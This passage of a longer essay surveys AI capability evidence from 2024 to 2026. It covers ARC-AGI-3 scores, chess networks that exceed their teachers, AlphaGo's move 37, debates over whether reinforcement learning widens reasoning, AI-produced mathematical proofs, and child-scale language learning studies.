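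The competition entries ran offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a freely available Chinese model. Separate copies of the model write programs that might turn the first grid into the second, and test them on the examples. Another copy inspects the results and revises the answers. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of cycle a refinement loop. It is closer to testing hypotheses than to recalling an answer, although the system can test only the rules that the model generates.

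### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple video games that come without rules or a stated goal. A player has to press buttons, see what happens, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* notes that the games use only basic ideas such as cause and effect and the persistence of objects, so knowledge of language or trivia doesn't help. A system also can't memorise the test games, because the organisers keep them hidden (ARC Prize, 2026). The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the number needed by people who had never seen the game.

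People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. At launch, the best AI models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is the source for two of the early results in the table. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the next OpenAI model's score of 7.8% scandalous. Two months later, scores were much higher.

| Model | Score reported by (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
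|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. Faisal reports the slightly higher figure from ARC Prize's December results.

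In the standard setup, the model remembers only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort in the adapted setup, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one.

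Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to treating the higher score as the model's own. This is a fair objection when comparing companies, because each company's adapter is different. But the adapter contains no information about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts, as human players do. The higher score therefore seems more informative about whether Astra can find an unfamiliar rule.

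With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more trial and error than people even after it could solve the games. ARC Prize took its human figures from about 500 members of the public, and for each level counted only those who finished it.

Astra also kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which actions should follow, in a compressed code it made up as it went along. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was building a map and testing it, whereas the taxi-route network had no way to detect the impossible streets in its map.

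In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is. Making changes partway through a game, like the detours in the taxi experiment, would be one way to test this.

### What Chollet concludes

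In an abstract for a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Later results don't directly contradict this, because the gains he has pointed to came from systems that work on the problem they are given, by reasoning at length or by testing and revising. But he had expected those gains to take longer. In February 2026, he forecast that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, according to a forum thread whose participants included intenex. Astra nearly did so by September. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to an earlier date.

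He had also warned in February that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories trained for the test. Practice on similar puzzles seems to have helped with earlier versions. ARC Prize (2025) found models that used the right colours for the numbers in ARC grids without being told which number stood for which colour. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on ARC-AGI-2, far more than o3 had scored despite its broad general knowledge. A score on these puzzles can therefore reflect skill at this kind of puzzle more than general intelligence.

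That makes ARC scores weaker evidence about performance on other tasks, but it doesn't mean the models got those scores by memorising, since the hidden games still have rules they haven't seen. ARC Prize says Astra's result is meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. ARC's games are small and fully predictable, with definite goals, unlike most real-life situations.

### The horse that could count

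Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure how machines think. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with its own cognitive mechanisms. She wants to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, which, like AI, can't be relied on to explain how they reached an answer.

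In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do mathematics, answering sums by tapping a hoof. A panel of experts found no trick. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had been watching for a slight head movement that questioners made, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number. Giving him more sums under the usual conditions would not have revealed this.

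Mitchell and colleagues looked for something similar in a 2025 study of AI models on a simpler variant of the ARC puzzles. They asked the models for both an answer and the rule behind it. When the grids were given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on accidental features of the examples. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply, yet many of the stated rules were right. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, as Haiku's account of its addition showed, but the study shows that equal scores can come with quite different rules.

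Her concern has practical support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's combined capability index.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro accepts that some doubts about test scores are reasonable, but thinks many critics would never accept any result. He calls their argument the *mimicry trap*. The critic starts by believing that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When such a being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the critic calls it imitation and keeps the belief.

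Gilestro's most painful example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston. Printers refused to believe that she had written her poems. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later accepted that the poems existed but still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, not the wrongs involved.

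He also describes an experiment from his own field, insect research, that changes the surface of a task. Bumblebees watched another bee roll the most distant of several balls to a target for a reward. When alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead. They had learned what the rolling was for rather than merely copying the movement.

To separate reasonable doubt from doubt that no evidence could change, Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that AI systems keep improving on new problems until they match or exceed human experts, and to say at what point they would stop calling it mimicry. A sceptic who can name no such point, or who appeals to a missing essence that makes no observable difference, is in his view no longer doing science. It is sensible to ask whether a model had seen the test questions, but not to dismiss every success because the model learned from data, since people learn from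 data too.

In a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, six language models agreed with expert ratings of news sites 85 to 97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless called the models' success an illusion of knowledge, which Gilestro sees as a double standard. But the models may have known the sites' reputations from their training text, which is a different skill from judging an article. Testing the models on invented news sites would settle this, because a model that only recalled reputations would do badly.

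Mitchell avoids the trap because she proposes better measurements without ruling out what they might find. Chollet meets Gilestro's demand even more clearly. He published tests that he expected to be hard for AI, and he changed his forecast when models passed them. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which counts against any charge that he moves the goalposts with each new version.

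Gilestro also wants people who credit AI with intelligence to say which failures would make them lower that judgement. ARC-AGI-4 may give both sides a chance to commit themselves, since it is due in early 2027 and, Faisal reports, will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

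## Can models go beyond the human work they learned from?

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI system had surpassed human ability. One premise of the argument for a ceiling is that a system that learns by copying people can do no better than the people it copies. Researchers can test this premise cleanly in chess, because players have ratings and a network can be trained on only the games of weak players.

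### Better than every teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, did this with about a billion games from the chess server Lichess. They kept only games by players rated below some limit and trained small transformers to predict the next character in the written record of each game. The networks received the moves and the final result, but no rules, picture of the board or indication of which moves were good. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

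One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, and another from players rated up to 1,300. Both played at about 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a 1,500 player takes about 95% of the points against a 1,000 player, so the first network was far better than anyone it had learned from.

The explanation lies in a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network picks each move as often as its training suggests people would. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest moves, by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose the players find the best move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. An exact copy also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared, and the best move's share becomes

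0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 90%

When the sampling temperature is close to zero, the network almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability. This is in effect a vote among the players whose games it learned from, and it cancels mistakes that differ from player to player. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a blunder that most other players would have avoided. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions.

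They also proved that the vote is necessary in their simplified setting, where every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. In that setting, an exact copy's average result is the average of its teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. So the premise about copying is true of exact copies but not of a copy that always takes the most popular move.

The vote has limits. A third network, which had learned from players rated up to 1,500, didn't exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the games. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a network at low temperature will fall into it every time. All three networks played at the level of an ordinary amateur, because a vote won't select a strong move that hardly anybody plays.

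### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was one that professionals would almost never play, and some people watching suspected a bug. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, explained the move in a 2026 essay, summarised in 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). AlphaGo used a network trained on human games to predict what a strong player would do, and this network gave the move odds of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo also searched through thousands of continuations and found that the move led to a better position. A program that only imitated human players would have rejected move 37, and sampling at a lower temperature would have made the move even less likely.

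In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games for training. AlphaGo Zero, and then AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), started with only the rules and at first played at random. In each position, the network suggests moves and a search explores the promising ones, usually finding a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the winner more accurately. The next search starts from better suggestions, and the cycle repeats. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates the results of its own search, which improve as the network does.

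After three days of playing itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155 games, lost 6 and drawn the rest in a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish.

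AlphaZero shows that a system can become superhuman without human examples at a game with known rules and a definite winner, but not that such a system captures the underlying principle. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned mainly by playing itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of games, largely by surrounding ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo judged which groups were safe by a rule of thumb that had worked in millions of games against itself but failed against this attack.

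Graepel thinks language models have the intuition of AlphaGo's first network but lack AlphaGo's search. He thinks written reasoning only prolongs the intuition, because the same next-token process produces every step. He also objects that a model keeps no explicit record of what it believes and how strongly, and that it often invents its explanations afterwards. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all this is true of people too, and asked whether he himself counted as able to reason. Graepel answered that people reason poorly unaided and much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud concluded that language models might need only similar tools.

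That seems right, and it means the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Both sides accept that something has to test the suggestions produced by intuition. They disagree about whether this requires a new design or whether an existing model with a good checker is enough.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Like AlphaZero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards learns from its own attempts. But the model starts from human text, and training can only reward solutions that the model produces. Training might therefore only increase how often the model gives good answers it could already give.

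Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero.

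| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model can reach both problems and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared 7- to 32-billion-parameter base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, success on the first attempt rose, but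 the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Tests on programming and on questions about pictures gave similar results.

A model given many attempts can also reach a right answer by luck, especially when the answer is a whole number. The researchers therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. Of 25 such school problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. On a much harder competition, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In these experiments, reinforcement learning didn't extend the range of problems a model could solve, but training a small model to imitate a stronger model's answers did.

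Several groups disputed the result. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that the earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on the tasks the starting model had been worst at. But on some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

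Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure. They counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, using another model to check the reasoning. On recent competition problems, the trained model kept its lead however many attempts the two models had. This conflicts with the hand checks, which covered far fewer problems but didn't depend on a model's judgement. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, Andre He and colleagues (2025) traced part of the narrowing to a common training algorithm, which strengthens solutions that are already frequent and neglects rare ones. Adding a reward for rare correct proofs improved results when the model had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the Yue study in its title and credits a planned progression of training problems.

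These results are compatible if the narrowing comes from particular training methods. Yue and colleagues suggest this when they call for more exploration and longer interaction with an environment, rather than concluding that reinforcement learning is useless.

Whether a base model "already" has an ability also depends on how many attempts it gets. The study acknowledges that random typing would produce any proof given enough attempts, but argues that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a practical number. That is fair for short problems, but less so for long ones. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes it in more than a third of attempts. No single step is new, but the trained model can write a proof that the base model, for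 practical purposes, can't. Being limited to steps the base model can already take therefore restricts a trained model less as tasks get longer.

### A new exponent for matrix multiplication

In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that people had worked on for decades. One concerns matrices, square tables of numbers that computers constantly multiply. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller matrices, so the saving repeats at every level. For n = 1,024, which can be halved ten times, the count falls from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million). In general the count grows as n^2.81.

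The smallest possible exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices is called ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers believed it was exactly 2. People had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reached 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it released a 111-page proof that no method can do better.

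The second result surprised specialists more. Earlier proofs showed only that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least some fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which left open whether the exponent is above 2. The new proof shows that it takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,024, that is about 3 million. The proof supposes that a faster method exists, then uses it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and the repeated shrinking would go below it, so the faster method can't exist. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof that ω, the exponent, is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer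 science.

### Polytopes with distant corners

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges you may need to walk along to get from one corner to another. Opposite corners of a cube are 3 edges apart, so its diameter is 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is ever more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded that limit by only about 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the diameter never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions.

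The polynomial Hirsch conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, because the textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner. Huiberts says in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts were divided and most wouldn't have bet either way. Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010, without success. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), he reports that OpenAI settled it on the same day as the matrix exponent, along with a second problem that he had given to another such collaboration.

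The conjecture is false by a wide margin. Even if a single step can cross a face of many dimensions, some polytopes have corners too far apart for the conjecture to hold. Nobody will encounter these polytopes in practice. Huiberts relays an AI system's estimate that the smallest one in the proof has 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros dimensions, or 10^(10¹⁹).

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this the model did alone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human guidance. Still, leading mathematicians had guided one another's work on this problem for years without solving it.

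### How new were the ideas?

A proof can go beyond everything people have proved while using only ideas they already had. The best evidence on this comes from an earlier result, a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI announced it in October as one of 377 results, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one only connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

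Experts also praised a geometry result from May 2026, which disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes them calling the method "clever" and "elegant", and says that it came from a straightforward query to a chatbot.

It is too early to say whether the November results go beyond the human work the models learned from. The October method for multiplying matrices grew out of Strassen's theory. Within weeks Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and other mathematicians had extended the result and shown that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4. Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. So people could learn the idea and build on it. The November proof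 looks more inventive. It gives each array of numbers a value that behaves like a distance, and derives 9/4 from the geometry of a tripod with three equal arms. But Maier had seen no specialist's public assessment of it by the end of November, and Huiberts hadn't read the Hirsch proof when she wrote about it.

The full Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that it had passed the checks by the next day. The article compares the event to move 37. But the proof has not been written out for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026)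 reports that a readable version would run to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Nobody can tell whether the proof contains new ideas until its ideas have been identified.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give insight, so something people can't understand isn't really a proof. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on what the system can do, because the Riemann hypothesis is true and no person had established it.

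"Synthesis" doesn't count for much against the AI systems either. Many admired human proofs also join existing ideas, which thousands of people knew but had failed to join. But synthesis doesn't show whether AI can supply the concepts themselves, or get ideas *originarily*, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would put it.

### What the checker contributes

In his 2025 debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski complained that when he asked a language model to prove something new, the proof usually contained a step that assumed the conclusion. He said newer models made the same mistake, but it was harder to spot. Lean rejects such a step automatically. Maier reports that OpenAI has had to withdraw three of the October manuscripts, none of which had been checked in Lean, because of a sign error.

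A checker also changes what pass@k means. In most work, one good answer among 128 is of little use, because somebody has to find it. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can find it, so a laboratory can make as many attempts as it can pay for. Lean lets a language model keep an unlikely idea because it works, even when imitation would have favoured a likelier one, which is roughly what search did for AlphaGo.

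Most research has no such checker. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, its researchers had to grade the results by hand. They found that no model met the standard of Epoch's staff. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. Two Claude models, however, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

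The models that produced the proofs were of the same generation as those in Epoch's test, or nearly so, yet a system that settles a decades-old conjecture has plainly not stopped at its first attempt. This is probably because in mathematics something outside the model rejects a failed attempt, while a mediocre research plan may not be obviously flawed. That explanation is an inference, though. Epoch's test was small and used one organisation's tasks and standards, and the company that produced the proofs may have used stronger models and far more computing time.

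In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The gap can grow even as AI improves at both kinds of task, if it improves faster at the verifiable ones. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results of freelance projects, have risen too.

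### Which ceiling is left

A system can outdo the people whose work it learned from. Models trained purely to imitate weak chess players' games show this, and the November proofs show it where it matters more, at the edge of what the best people can do. Thane Ruthenis had said that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions, so he now has good reason to revisit them.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that pretraining alone can't take a model far beyond the human work it learned from. The chess networks gained a few hundred rating points from averaging and then stopped improving, and no one has shown a base model producing anything like the matrix proof. But few developers rely on pretraining alone, so we can infer little from this limit about the systems people use. The claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base may be true for some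 training methods. Even then, a trained model could complete very long chains of steps that its base model almost never would.

The claim about open-ended work still holds for today's systems. To prove that the limit is permanent, someone would have to show either that the skills models learn on checkable problems don't carry over to open-ended work, however much developers scale the training, or that nobody can build good enough checks for that work. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets. An obvious substitute for a missing checker is a model that grades other models' work, but Epoch found that the models it tested rated their own output above better work by people. Training against such a judge would reward the habits that Epoch's graders marked down.

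## Can models learn from as little experience as people do?

A network may contain a good method for adding numbers and still lack a good method for learning. Some sceptics who accept that models do well at mathematics and programming now say that models lack the principle of learning itself. They argue that models, unlike people, can't learn something new from a few examples and retain it.

The claim concerns both *data efficiency*, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and *continual learning*, which is lasting improvement from experience gained after initial training. Most language models in use don't learn continually, because developers freeze their parameters before release.

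### Words heard and miles driven

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher estimate of about 50 million words by the age of five, when children seem to handle syntax much as adults do. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words, which is 30,000 times that five-year total. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) calculates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

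These ratios exaggerate the difference, because Llama 2 also learned some law, medicine and programming, which five-year-olds don't know. The child also gets a lot of information from sight, touch and other people's reactions.

Driving gives a similar ratio. Many American states require learners to complete about 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, some months before the company opened a driverless service to the general public. That is about 13,000 times as far, without counting billions of simulated miles. But many of Waymo's miles tested what the system could already do, and a teenage learner has spent sixteen years finding out how objects and people move.

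Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks such differences reflect a basic weakness in the models. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expected that another student, who does well after practising for 100 hours, would probably have the better career.

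Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people to see and move, which would help explain how quickly they learn to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning than models do.

The size of the human genome gives some support to the idea that evolution gave us a general way of learning rather than a huge store of knowledge. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds less than 800 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 70B. But a modest set of built-in ideas about objects, people and language could also fit in that space, so the genome's size isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

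### Eight babies and eight networks

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Wilkins (2026) repeated the remark in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Frank was giving his expert judgement, not reporting a new experiment.

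In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues at Princeton (2026) recorded fifteen American families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days. They have so far extracted the speech from eight children's recordings, between 6 and 27 million words per child, and trained a separate network on each child's data.

Each network started with random parameters and received the speech in the order the child had heard it. One part of the network sorted the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and another part learned to predict the next unit. At the end of every simulated day, the network processed earlier speech again, mostly from recent days.

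After 12 to 15 simulated months, the networks could distinguish nearly all of the 39 English speech sounds. They then learned words at about the same rate as the children. The researchers compared each network's progress with parents' monthly reports on a standard list of 649 words. Network and child reached the same points on the list an average of 22 days apart.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers adjusted three settings of each network, including how fast it learned, to fit the child, and they replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts. Most importantly, they counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sound in at least 15 places. A network could pass this test for "ball" without connecting the word to any ball, whereas the parents reported which words their children understood.

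The networks also needed a lot of repetition. In the case the researchers studied most closely, the network learned very little from hearing each day's speech once and needed 25 to 30 exposures. The child in that case eventually had about eight hours of speech a day, so the network was replaying around 200 hours each night. If babies do the same in their sleep, they must replay speech about twenty times faster than people talk. Sleeping rats replay recent experiences at several times the original speed, so the idea isn't absurd, but nobody has shown that babies replay speech on this scale.

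Even so, the experiment shows that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can find speech sounds and word forms in what one child hears. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that *Science* has published the study and that the team plans to add gestures and facial expressions.

Earlier work suggests that pictures can help models learn what some words mean. In a 2024 study that Scientific American covered, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera worn by one child, along with the words spoken at the time. When they named an object and showed the network four images, it chose the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

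### Grammar from 10 million words

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, train a language model on at most 10 million words, or 100 million in a larger category. The competition tests the models' grammar, commonly with BLiMP, which uses pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

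The table gives results that Bazin and colleagues collected from the first three rounds and related studies.

| Model | Words of training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| One person | – | about 90% |
| Twenty people's pooled answers | – | 96% |

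GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, outperformed GPT-2, trained on 100 million, at choosing the better of two sentences. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks using the words on either side. The "nonsense generator" Frank described is therefore partly the result of an old design. However, choosing between two sentences is much easier than holding a conversation.

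The models do far worse on constructions that children rarely hear. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them, and did barely better than chance at forming questions like the one about the dog that can bark. Training it on 50 million words didn't help with questions. So transformers can learn the grammatical rule from artificial sentences, as Ahuja's experiment showed, but these models didn't learn it from a child-sized amount of ordinary language.

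The label "child-sized" also overstates how closely the training resembles a child's experience. Until 2025, the rules didn't limit how many times a model could train on its text, and they now allow ten passes. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's text was speech addressed to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) adds that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training, and that adding images hadn't helped.

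Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on speech instead of text such as Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children, and conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed the idea that children need innate knowledge of grammar. BabyLM's fourth round adds Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

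### Copying a learner without copying the learning

Data efficiency can improve gradually, as it has in BabyLM. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more fundamental objection about continual learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*.

Suppose a program learns a video game by adjusting its parameters as it plays. Engineers train a second network to copy its play, then freeze the copy's parameters. The first program goes on learning, and after a few million more adjustments it uses new tactics. To match it, the copy would have to work out what all those adjustments would have done, using only the temporary activity inside its frozen network. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. The copy has the skill the first program had when the copying stopped, without the learning process that keeps improving the first program.

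Language models learn by copying text from people, who also change as they learn. Developers could add a program that keeps training the model on new data, but the continual learning would then come from that program rather than from imitation.

One reply is that a model does learn from whatever is in its *context*, the text it can read at one time. Byrnes challenges this with a thought experiment. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

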